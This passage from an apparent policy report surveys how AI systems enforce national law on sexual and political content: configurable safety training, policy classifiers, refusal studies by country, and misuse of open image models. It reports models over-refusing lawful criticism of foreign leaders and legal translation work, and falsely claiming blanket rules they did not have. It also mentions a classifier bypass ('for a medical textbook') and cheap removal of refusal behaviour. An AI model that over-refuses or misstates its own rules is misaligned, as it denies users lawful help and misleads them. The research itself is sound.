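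Legal language in a prompt can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) took prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful, and added a prefix that referred to a supreme court. On sexual topics, the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, rose from 9% to 56% in French and from 6% to 59% in German. The rate for Gemma 4 E4B rose only from 3% to 6% in French and from 2% to 7% in German. The prefix was not a country's statute, so pasting in Article 14-2 might have a different effect. An operator should still test a new legal instruction on harmless requests before using it, because the effect varies so much between models.

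### Models trained to follow a supplied policy

Developers can also train a model to follow whatever safety policy it receives. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) did this in *Controllable Safety Alignment* with "safety configs", plain-language descriptions of what the model may and may not produce. They paired each training prompt with several configs, so that the same request was allowed under some and forbidden under others. They then generated several responses to each pair and scored them, with a small penalty for including an allowed risk, a larger one for failing to address the request, and the largest for including a forbidden risk. The model learned to prefer the responses with the smallest penalties.

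The researchers kept weapons, drugs and sexual content out of the training configs to test how well the skill carried over to new rules. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on 3,200 test prompts.

| Method | Helpful and within the policy: familiar / new configs | Helpful but against the policy: familiar / new configs |
|---|---|---|
| Config in the system prompt, no extra training | 23.7% / 14.7% | 2.0% / 2.9% |
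| Trained to follow configs | 52.0% / 42.8% | 5.2% / 8.0% |
| Trained, with a filter on the answers | 45.5% / 36.6% | 3.0% / 4.0% |

Training roughly tripled the helpful, permitted answers under new configurations, but it also nearly tripled the forbidden ones. A filter halved the forbidden answers but also reduced the permitted ones. The percentages of helpful answers could not reach 100% because some test prompts asked only for forbidden material.

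Zhang and colleagues combined these results into a score. Each answer is rated from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, and that rating is added if the answer obeys the config and subtracted if it does not. A refusal scores zero. A forbidden answer therefore cancels out an equally helpful permitted one, which is reasonable for swearing in a video game but far too lenient for answers that break the law.

In another test, a config for a book publisher in "Arab and Islamic regions" ruled out alcoholic drinks, and the user asked for a story about someone who opens a bar. The trained model wrote about a bar that serves juice, coffee and tea. Changing the content this way can be more useful than refusing. But the story also presented the publisher's preference as law, stating that alcohol is prohibited in those regions, which is false for several of the countries concerned.

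The researchers recommend that only authorised customers supply configs, that the provider review each one, and that ordinary users never be able to edit them. For a country's criminal law, the operator should write the config itself, because a user who could edit it would choose a more permissive country.

Yin and colleagues trained a model more directly on local norms and laws, showing it good answers alongside answers that cited the wrong rule or were the wrong type of response. The 7-billion-parameter model chose the right type of response only 47.3% of the time, though this was well above GPT-4-turbo's rate.

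### Classifiers that apply a written policy

A separate classifier can enforce a local rule even if the main model does not follow it. Developers usually train a classifier on thousands of labelled examples without giving it the policy behind the labels. OpenAI's open-weight classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, instead takes the policy as input each time it runs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, to check its image and video generators' output step by step.

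Reasoning about a written policy takes a lot of computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total. In some areas, OpenAI reduces the load by using small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs closer review. The public version handles only text, so it could check a request for an image but not the resulting image.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. The 120b version was correct 46.3% of the time and Safety Reasoner 52.2%, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these figures, since a classifier that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would score about 47%. But errors would compound in the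 same way for an operator that applied the laws of thirty countries at once. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, so a dedicated classifier makes sense for the global floor, which rarely changes.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how classifiers and general models handle more complicated policies. Each test gave the system a conversation and a policy of 16 to 33 rules on average, and asked which rules the conversation broke. The easiest policies contained independent rules. Harder ones added exceptions and conditions, as statutes do. The hardest used invented terms for similar rules, to imitate a policy written after the model's training. The table shows how often two of the systems identified exactly the right set of broken rules.

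| Policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 54.0% | 47.8% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 51.5% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Invented terminology | 12.9% | 12.1% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

A blocking system does not need to identify the exact set of broken rules, since one is enough to refuse. Real statutes also use more familiar words than the invented policies, and newer models would probably score higher. Still, the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is a strong reason not to paste a whole statute into a small classifier. Checking one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions attached, recovered most of the loss. This supports classifying by legal element, although it requires more calls to the classifier.

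Exceptions caused most of the errors on the middle level. Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it did not apply. A user could get a nude image this way by adding "for a medical textbook" to the request.

*SingGuard* (2026), a family of classifiers from the Chinese company Ant Group, classifies images as well as text. One test changed the rules so that the correct answer differed from the classifier's default. In its slow mode, SingGuard enforced a new ban 57.0% of the time and stopped enforcing a lifted one 72.2% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model without SingGuard's training, scored 38.0% and 73.8%. The training therefore made SingGuard better at enforcing new bans, but not at dropping old ones. Slow mode took 7.28 seconds per item and fast mode took 0.43. A hybrid mode, which reasons only about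 uncertain cases, took 0.67 seconds and was almost as accurate overall as slow mode.

Other results also suggest that classifiers depend heavily on the policies used to develop them. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image classifiers on 28 policy variants and found existing ones brittle when the policy changed. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier for AI agents that accepts up to 100 user-written rules. Its mid-sized version was 89.3% accurate on the paper's own test but 71.8% on DynaBench, an older test from a different team. That team's own classifier, DynaGuard, scored 80.1% on DynaBench but 64.1% on the AdaGuard test. An operator should not expect a published accuracy figure to hold for its own list of national laws.

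### Steering the model and building regional versions

Conditional activation steering changes a model's internal state while it runs. Researchers find one numerical pattern associated with refusing and another associated with a condition, such as a topic. The software compares the model's internal state with the condition pattern at a chosen layer. If the similarity is on the specified side of a threshold, the software adds the refusal pattern, which makes the model more likely to refuse.

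*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) reports that the results depend heavily on the choice of layer, threshold and direction of comparison. Refusals can be inconsistent even when the software detects the condition correctly. An operator could turn the steering on for one country, but the method seems better suited to detecting a broad topic such as "sexual content" than to distinguishing underwear from swimwear. The method also provides no written rule for a lawyer to inspect.

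A separate regional version gives the operator more control because it can have its own training, prompt and filters. OpenAI is piloting a localised ChatGPT for students in Estonia, which adapts to the local curriculum and teaching methods. The company says localisation may change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts. The pilot shows that a company can maintain a national version, but it provides little evidence of how one would handle sexual content. A version for each country would require much more testing, and a traveller could still end up with the wrong one. Regional versions make more sense for countries with large markets and unusual laws than for those whose statutes differ only slightly.

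### Safety data from particular countries

All of these methods need local examples for training or testing. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) notes that many developers translate English safety data, which often misses regional norms. Its classifiers, built from data created for Southeast Asia, detected regionally sensitive material better than existing ones.

Commercial filters can do very badly on such material. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested them on culturally specific prompts in the languages of seven Southeast Asian countries. Google Model Armor averaged an F1 score of 27.0 out of 100, and Azure AI Content Safety averaged 7.9. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Azure's filter wrongly flagged only 2.6% of harmless prompts, so its low score came from missing harmful ones.

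Korean resources include *AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025), which describes datasets for finding risks of generative AI in Korean society, and *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a safety benchmark for Korean cultural risks that covers more than text. A safeguard built for one country may not work in another, even if they share a language. *TWGuard* (2026) treats this as an open question and studies it in Taiwan.

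Cultural data is a poor substitute for legal data, though. *CultureGuard* (2025) adapts examples to a region by changing details such as names, festivals and clothing, but keeps the message and intent. That works for insults, but the same request for a sexual drawing can be lawful in Japan and a serious crime in South Korea. SafeWorld does include 6,652 public policies, which GPT-4-turbo drafted and other models and crowd workers then checked. Crowd workers can confirm that a gift is offensive in their country, but they are less likely to know whether wet swimwear counts as underwear. An operator that wants to enforce Article 14-2 needs test pictures labelled by Korean lawyers, including nearly identical pairs in which one picture violates the article and the other does not.

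### A decision rule for uncertain locations

The location signals produce probabilities, so the operator needs a rule for acting on them. Let *p* be the probability that the user is in a given country, *c* the harm and legal liability from answering there, and *V* the value of answering. A simple rule is to multiply *p* by *c* for each possible country, add up the results to get the expected harm and liability, and refuse if that total is greater than *V*.

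As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a user privately generates a realistic nude of an invented adult, and *V* is 1. The loss is 0.2 in England, where such a picture is generally lawful but the system might have misjudged the figure's age. In South Korea it is 0.6 today, because publishing the picture could break obscenity law, and 10 if the bill on fictional people passes. It is 40 for a company that sells the service in China, where developers have gone to prison.

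| What the signals suggest | Expected cost today | Expected cost if the Korean bill passes |
|---|---|---|
| England, 100% | 0.20: answer | 0.20: answer |
| England 95%, South Korea 5% | 0.22: answer | 0.69: answer |
| England 60%, South Korea 40% | 0.36: answer | 4.12: refuse |
| England 85%, South Korea 10%, China 5% | 2.23: refuse | 3.17: refuse |
| South Korea, 100% | 0.60: answer | 10.00: refuse |

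If the bill passes and the user can only be in England or South Korea, the operator should refuse once the probability of South Korea exceeds about 8%. The figure for China has even more influence, since a 5% chance that the user is there is enough for a refusal even though the user is probably in England. A company with no staff or customers in China might set that figure at 4 instead of 40, which would lower today's total in the fourth row from 2.23 to 0.43.

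The operator could also ask the user. Suppose the bill has passed, the signals suggest a 60% chance that the user is in England and a 40% chance that they are in South Korea, and everyone in England answers truthfully. If one in ten users in South Korea falsely claims to be in England, then 6.25% of those who say "England" are really in South Korea. The expected loss from answering falls to 0.81, and the operator can answer. If half of the users in South Korea lie, the share rises to 25% and the expected loss is 2.65, so the operator should refuse. Asking therefore helps only while most users have little reason to lie, which is less likely when a ban is well known.

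In the same calculation, location hardly matters for the private nude. The harm to the woman in the photograph might be 20 on this scale wherever the user is, so the total is far above 1 in every row. An operator that treats any breach of any country's law as unacceptable gives a breach infinite weight. The model then refuses if there is even a tiny chance that the user is in the strictest country, so every user is held to that country's law.

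The rule depends on estimates that nobody can make accurately, such as how much harm a fake nude does or how much value an erotic picture has. An operator should at least assess harm to people separately from its own legal risk. If it combines them too early, a low chance of a fine could lead it to overlook a serious injury to someone else.

### What the system cannot see

Better location data would not reveal consent, true age or the user's plans. Whether a described person is invented is also partly a guess by the model, since a user can describe a neighbour in detail without naming her.

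The operator has to get such facts from outside the model. It can check the user's age, or ask the person depicted to confirm consent from their own account with a matching photograph. A matching photograph shows that the right person responded, but not whether they were pressured. These checks also require the operator to collect sensitive data, which may be hard to justify for a general image editor. Without such evidence, when a user asks to undress a real person, it is safer to assume that the person has not consented.

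### When the law changes after training

South Korea's 2024 amendment on sexual deepfakes took effect 20 days after the vote. Britain's new pornography offences and the EU's bans on AI systems started within a month of each other in late 2026. A model trained on the earlier rules would have been out of date each time, and retraining and testing a large model for every amendment is impractical.

Developers should therefore train the model to apply the global floor and to follow supplied rules in general, and keep national law in editable records. Each record can switch on automatically on the date its law takes effect. Court decisions should be recorded and dated in the same way, because a ruling can change what a statute covers without changing its text.

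Updating the record does not guarantee that the system will follow it. SingGuard missed 43% of the material that a newly added rule prohibited, even when given the rule. Before a law takes effect, the operator should test the new rule on requests just inside and just outside its scope. The operator should repeat the test when a ban ends, because the system can keep refusing requests that the ban covered.

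Refusing new requests also doesn't remove pictures that users have already made. When a new law covers existing files, as South Korea's did, an image generator that stores its users' pictures would also need to search them.

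## How refusals by current models track national law

Developers can give a model each country's rules, but researchers have mostly tested models without them. Those models' refusals came from general training, and some still differed by country. The tests mainly covered political speech, ordinary crime and court documents. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether refusals of sexual requests follow national law, so the evidence on sexual material is indirect.

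### Political criticism in ten places

In March 2026 the Oversight Board sent seven types of request to ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two types asked for material criticizing a leader or institution, one for a protest flyer and the other for a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the leader or institution had done a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest. The other two asked for an argument justifying violence against the leader or institution and a limerick depicting that violence.

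Each request concerned one of ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or hardly enforce them. In each place the targets were a named leader, a public office, an institution and the government as a whole. The Board repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

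All requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address. They went through the programming interfaces that businesses use, with the cloud companies' extra content filters switched off. The results therefore describe the underlying models, not any consumer chatbot. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral counted as a refusal.

The models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive group, with a plausible range of 2.75 to 27.1. The range is wide partly because the sample has only ten places. Refusal rates for the other requests did not clearly differ between the two groups. Models refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and refused requests about violence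 94% of the time for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones.

The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives refusal rates for flyers and limericks for eight of the ten.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
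| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google made both Gemini models, and only one of them shows a gap. A company-wide policy on foreign governments would have trouble explaining that.

### Laws that reach users they do not bind

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against the Thai king, all five against the Saudi crown prince and all five against China's president, Xi Jinping. In some of these refusals, it claimed to make no such material about any political leader. But it made all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro also claimed it could not produce criticism of heads of state, but it made every flyer against Trump. As far as the Board could tell, neither model had such a general rule.

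Other refusals cited actual law. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal penalties and lèse-majesté, the offence of insulting a monarch, for almost every request about the Thai and Cambodian kings. Llama 4 Maverick warned that criticising government leaders can be illegal in some places, including China.

The requests named only the country the user wanted to write about and gave no indication that its laws applied to the user. A proper local rule would depend on where the user is. Someone in Brisbane who writes a rude limerick about the Thai king breaks no Australian law, but a refusal extends the Thai restriction to them without an order from a Thai court. The refusal affects everyone who uses the model, including people whose own law protects the criticism, and it can carry over into any product built on the model.

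Refusals of the flyer request are harder to interpret than refusals of the limerick, because someone who mentions a protest in Thailand may well be there, and a refusal might reflect concern for that person's safety. Some of the opinion answers support this reading. When models answered that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their rationales mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments.

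Taiwan is stronger evidence against the idea that the models had learned the law. It permits political criticism but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Turkey actively enforces its restrictions, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick made every flyer against President Erdoğan. The models seem to have learned which subjects are politically risky, and these only partly overlap with the subjects the law restricts. The Board does not claim to know the cause, but lists training data, safety training and deliberate restrictions as possibilities.

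Models also refuse material about politicians whom anyone may legally criticise. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used Wikipedia articles to track refusals from July to September 2025. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time, most often on articles about American political figures, especially Joe Biden. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the time, so a single change of model can make published refusal rates obsolete. DeepSeek refused at nearly the same rate in English (2.5%) and Chinese (2.7%), but on different subjects.

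A model may comply with a law even when it identifies that law as repressive. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules.

### A study that found no difference between countries

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) concluded that refusal patterns do not differ across countries. They tested seven models on 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia, sometimes at a government's request. The other half were prompts sensitive in China that a language model rewrote for the United States, France, China, Russia, Italy and Israel.

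The paper's results support a narrower conclusion. The models refused the Chinese and Russian versions most and the American and French versions least, and the paper reports these differences as statistically significant. But the models' refusal rates relative to each other stayed stable, since a model that refused often for one country tended to refuse often for the others. That is compatible with the Board's finding.

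The two studies also differed in their models, prompts and scoring. Six of the seven models that Yadav and colleagues tested were open-weight, several of them small, and the seventh was GPT-4o. The Board tested later commercial models. It also kept the wording of each request fixed and changed only the place and target, whereas much of the rewritten material that Yadav and colleagues used would be contentious anywhere. Such prompts raise refusals for every country, which leaves less room for a gap between countries. Yadav and colleagues counted only complete refusals in their main rate, so a bland flyer would not count, and they did not group countries by how strictly they punish criticism. The Board's design is therefore the better test of whether restrictive law predicts refusals, although it relies on far fewer prompts.

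*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a smaller comparison, also found that Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 North Korean items and 20 of 60 American ones, while Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none.

### Requests drawn from court judgments

A model can also make the opposite mistake and help with something the relevant law forbids. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called EVIL to measure this. It contains 5,747 instructions covering 269 types of offence, about half from Chinese judgments and half from American ones. A language model turned each case into a first-person account. The researchers then added a question, such as how to carry out the crime or how to excuse it afterwards.

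Another model checked whether each response gave help and whether it named the kind of legal risk in the original judgment. The table shows rounded figures for six of the tested models.

| Model | Helped: China / US | Named the right legal risk: China / US |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral 24B | 85% / 75% | 7% / 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% / 47% | 59% / 55% |
| GPT-4o | 43% / 43% | 7% / 15% |
| o3-mini | 40% / 29% | 3% / 4% |
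| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18% / 33% | 74% / 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% / 15% | under 1% / 3% |

Llama 3.1 gave the least help, but most of its refusals were a single sentence that named no law. Its low score in the last column does not prove that it lacked information about the offences, because the benchmark gives credit only when a response includes that information unprompted. DeepSeek-R1 named the right risk more often than it withheld help, so in at least a few cases it must have identified the offence and helped anyway.

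The models helped more with minor and non-violent crimes. For drug offences, smuggling, disorderly conduct and illegal gambling, they withheld help less than 60% of the time on average in both countries. In the Chinese cases, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 withheld help more often as the actual sentences got longer. The models seem to have been trained to refuse help with conduct that seems serious, with little attention to what a statute covers. Models trained this way could be more likely to help with a recent offence that carries a short maximum sentence, such as creating intimate fakes in England.

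These models, from 2024 and 2025, are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current assistants behave. The benchmark also compares different crimes from two countries, so it does not test whether a model changes its answer when the same act is legal in one country and criminal in another.

### Newer models and local knowledge

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It covers ten countries, each in one main language. It contains 4,500 disguised requests for harmful help that involve local institutions or platforms, and 1,000 ordinary tasks with a local taboo or legal problem hidden in the details.

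On the disguised requests, ten leading models gave unsafe responses 34.5% of the time for the United States, 52.8% for South Korea and 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates. Individual models ranged from 2.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3. These rates are far higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers kept only requests that had already worked on other models. Each country was also tested in its own language, so the gap between the United States and South Korea could come from the country or the language.

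The models identified the local problem 49.9% of the time when it was buried in an ordinary task, and 83.2% of the time when a short question put it in plain view. They could therefore often recognize a norm that they did not apply unprompted. The rate for buried problems was 69.5% for the United States, 59.8% for South Korea and 37.7% for India.

The disguised requests cover fifty topics in each country, including deepfake pornography. Legal risks, such as lèse-majesté and rules on online speech, make up a quarter of the ordinary tasks. The benchmark's main results do not score either separately, so they do not show how well models know deepfake law.

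Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models that developers had built for particular countries. Most identified fewer than 15% of the buried problems, so training a model for one country does not guarantee that it has learned the country's rules. Some of these models looked safe only because their replies were irrelevant or incoherent. Of the seven that gave unsafe responses less than 35% of the time, four gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than refusals. Counting every unhelpful reply as a refusal would therefore overstate how often these models refuse.

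### The same law in several languages

Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court works in German, French and Italian, so its rulings can help separate the effect of language on refusals from the effect of law. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models to translate or summarise 100 passages from the court's published criminal rulings, 89% of them about sexual offences or minors. They used 5,200 prompts in those three languages and English. Court staff do this work routinely, so every refusal was a mistake.

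Two of the models refused a noticeable share of the translations, and the rate depended on the language they had to write in.

| Model | German | French | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 13.6% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.6% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 4.4% |

Two other models hardly ever refused but often added content warnings. Gemma 4 added them to 41.2% of its translations into English and 20.2% of those into Italian. Qwen3 neither refused nor added warnings. No language drew the strictest responses from every model, which suggests that the differences come from uneven safety training rather than the languages themselves.

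Writing the instruction in the language of the passage, instead of the language of the translation or summary, also raised the odds of refusal, by a factor of about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. Wuhrmann and colleagues sent each prompt three times and attributed 27% of the variation in outcomes to randomness, so a journalist or regulator who tries a request once in each country could easily mistake chance for a difference between countries.

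The effect of legal wording in a prompt also depended on the language. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* repeated its experiment on 1,652 paragraphs from real Swiss judgments, asking small models to extract the key information. When the prompt identified the user as legal counsel for a national supreme court, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 69.0% in English, but only from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. The rate for Apertus 8B, a Swiss model, rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French and from 0.8% to 2.5% in German. Gemma 4 and Qwen3 hardly ever refused.

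Two of the four models refused more often when the user's job made the request more legitimate. All four had about eight billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may be more consistent.

### What safety training costs in each language

Refusal rates don't count answers that comply but leave out useful detail. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to measure both refusals and these incomplete answers. They gave harmless requests that look harmful to four open-weight models and to versions of those models that lacked the refusal behaviour. A judging model then decided which of the two answers was more helpful.

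The safety cost in a language is the probability that the judge prefers the answer from the version without refusal behaviour. To compare languages, the researchers subtracted the cost in English:

gap(L) = cost(L) − cost(English)

A positive gap means that safety training reduces the usefulness of answers more in language L than in English. The table shows the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Korean | Average of Korean, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai |
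|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +20.1 | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +12.2 | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.8 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | −13.6 | −10.3 |

Korean speakers also got less protection from Qwen3, despite its apparently favourable negative figures, because its safety behaviour often failed to activate outside English. In its review of related research, *PowerBench* (2026) describes evidence from four open models that may explain this. It suggests that the models register the meaning of harmful prompts in African languages but do not pass it to the refusal mechanism they learned in English.

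A judge might give longer answers higher scores because of their length. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the average gap fell to 13.3 points for Gemma 3 and 8.0 for Qwen2.5, so length explains some but not most of the effect. On two of the three sets of requests, refusals accounted for little of the loss, and much of it came from less informative answers.

A company can therefore write one policy for the whole world and still give Korean speakers a different service from English speakers. However, the researchers labelled only 9 of the 300 test prompts in each language as sexual.

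### Tests of sexual requests

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put faces onto nude images. About 70% complied, and the other 30% refused because of some kind of safeguard. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether refusals track national law, but it did not compare countries. The services are also specialised, so the rate should not be applied to general chatbots or image generators.

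Tests are scarce partly because a successful request can produce an illegal picture, and partly because researchers need a correct answer to score against and legal terms are often too vague to provide one. Mai and colleagues point out that existing guidance does not specify how closely a generated face must resemble a real person for that person to count as identifiable. Software and human viewers can disagree about the resemblance. Lawyers would therefore need to settle such cases before researchers could score refusals in a benchmark on sexual deepfakes.

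The Swiss results on language are probably the most relevant here, because most of the passages described sexual offences. But translating a judgment is very different from writing erotica, and none of these studies compared refusals by image generators, which usually have separate filters.

The political results probably apply to only some sexual requests. Models refused nearly all requests about violence whichever country was involved, presumably because developers had trained them firmly to do so. A well-protected product should refuse requests for the private nude and the composite just as consistently. Refusals of the story about adults and the invented adult could vary more, because developers disagree about how much lawful sexual material to allow. A model might refuse an erotic story set in Riyadh and write the same story set in Chicago, even though both users live in Chicago.

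Researchers could test this with the story about adults, which is generally lawful to request in the United States and England. They would need to vary the user's stated country, the prompt's language and the story's setting separately, and repeat each request several times. If only the setting changed the refusal rate, the model would be responding to where the story takes place rather than to the law that applies to the user.

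## Open-weight models

Applying a country's rules to a hosted model always depends on an operator who estimates where the user is and adds the right instruction or filter. An open-weight model that someone downloads and runs at home has no such operator. It receives a prompt and perhaps a picture, but no network address or billing country, so it can't determine which country the user is in unless the user mentions it, and the user can lie.

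The developer cannot update these copies either. When South Korea extended its deepfake law in October 2024, the operator of a hosted image generator could have changed its filter the same day. A copy downloaded that September still behaves as it did then, and the developer probably doesn't know who has it.

People can also modify their copies. Removing refusal behaviour takes far less computing power than training a model, and modified versions circulate online, so most people who want one don't have to make it themselves. Many open image models were never trained to refuse. The original Stable Diffusion came with a separate filter that checked finished pictures, but anyone running the model could leave it out. Such a model's output depends mostly on what it learned to draw and on the people who distribute and run it.

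### Counts of AI-made abuse images

The best-known figures on misuse come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), whose analysts assess material reported by the public or found in their own searches.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI-made abuse material | 193 | 491 | — |
| Criminal still images | about 7,000 | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| Criminal videos | 13 | 3,443 | — |

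The counts of reports and videos come from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The image counts for 2025 and 2026 come from Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The figure of 7,000 is an estimate, calculated as the IWF's two-year total of 15,036 minus the 2025 total.

The number of videos rose enormously in 2025, but the number of still images apparently fell by about a third. The 40% rise in Pandey's headline therefore compares the first half of 2026 with all of 2025, when the number of images was low. Even so, if the second half of 2026 matches the first, the annual number of images will be about 80% higher than in 2024.

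The IWF cautions that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look. It suggests that the open video models released in 2025 may have contributed to the rise in videos. Its analysts saw offenders start using these models immediately, but the IWF does not record such changes systematically.

None of these counts identifies the model that made an image, so the evidence about open models comes from monitoring offenders' forums. According to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), open models remain the "tool of choice" because they run on the offender's own machine, where no company moderates the results. Some forums ban members who use hosted generators such as Grok, for fear that the operator could identify them. In December 2025, one forum offered 202 models, including some that reproduce the likenesses of identified abuse victims and child actors.

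This is good evidence about organised offenders who care about anonymity, but much weaker evidence about a teenager who fakes a nude of a classmate and probably uses whichever app is easiest. The counts also miss material that people keep offline or exchange through encrypted services.

### Models of real people

Adults are targets too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, analysed the public descriptions of model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai, two websites where people share models. A variant is a modified version of a general model, often a small add-on file that makes the model good at depicting one subject, such as a particular person's face.

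"Deepfakes on Demand" found almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake model variants, most of them on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of the variants. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

The study counted downloads of model variants, not the images people made with them. A variant that reproduces a face can make a film poster as well as a fake nude, and one user may download dozens. But many of the descriptions signalled an intention to make sexual images, and an innocent interest in portraits is unlikely to explain the 96% figure.

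These variants also make it harder for a developer to decide before release whom its model will depict. The general model may never have been trained on a photograph of the Instagram user. Someone else adds her likeness later, using pictures she posted.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported child sexual abuse images in the training data for some of the most popular open image models. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* examined LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned images on the web. Developers had used parts of the list to train the first versions of Stable Diffusion.

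Thiel compared pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and used classifiers to look for others. The search produced 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000. That is fewer than one in a million, but it is a minimum, because many links had stopped working and fingerprints only match images that someone has already identified.

LAION, the non-profit behind the list, withdrew it. In August 2024 it published a version without 2,236 links to suspected abuse material, which it had identified with help from the IWF and others. Around the same time, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page, but other people had copies and put the model back online.

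Thiel did not claim that the images alone explained what the models could do. A model that has learned what children and sexual activity look like can combine the two, as the IWF also points out. Removing abuse images from training data is still necessary, because nobody should train a product on recordings of a crime against a child, but it does not remove this ability.

### Leaving sexual images out of the training data

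To keep the ability weak, a developer has to filter a much larger category of lawful pictures out of the training data. Stability AI applied a strict adult-content filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and users complained that the model drew bodies badly. Within two weeks the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter. Many users stayed with version 1.5, so the safer model did not replace the less safe one.

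Filtering has worked better for specialised text. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtered language models, removing material about biological threats took less than 1% of the total training computation. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, and the study reports no loss of unrelated abilities. Image models are unlikely to show the same resistance, because a nude body is much easier to teach than virology and pictures of adults are widely available.

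Developers can also separate sexual content from images of children in training data. Guidance from the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommends this, and in 2024 several large developers, including Stability AI, Google and OpenAI, signed child-safety commitments organised by the two groups. Because a model can combine what it learns from different pictures, the developer has to leave one of the two categories out of the training data altogether.

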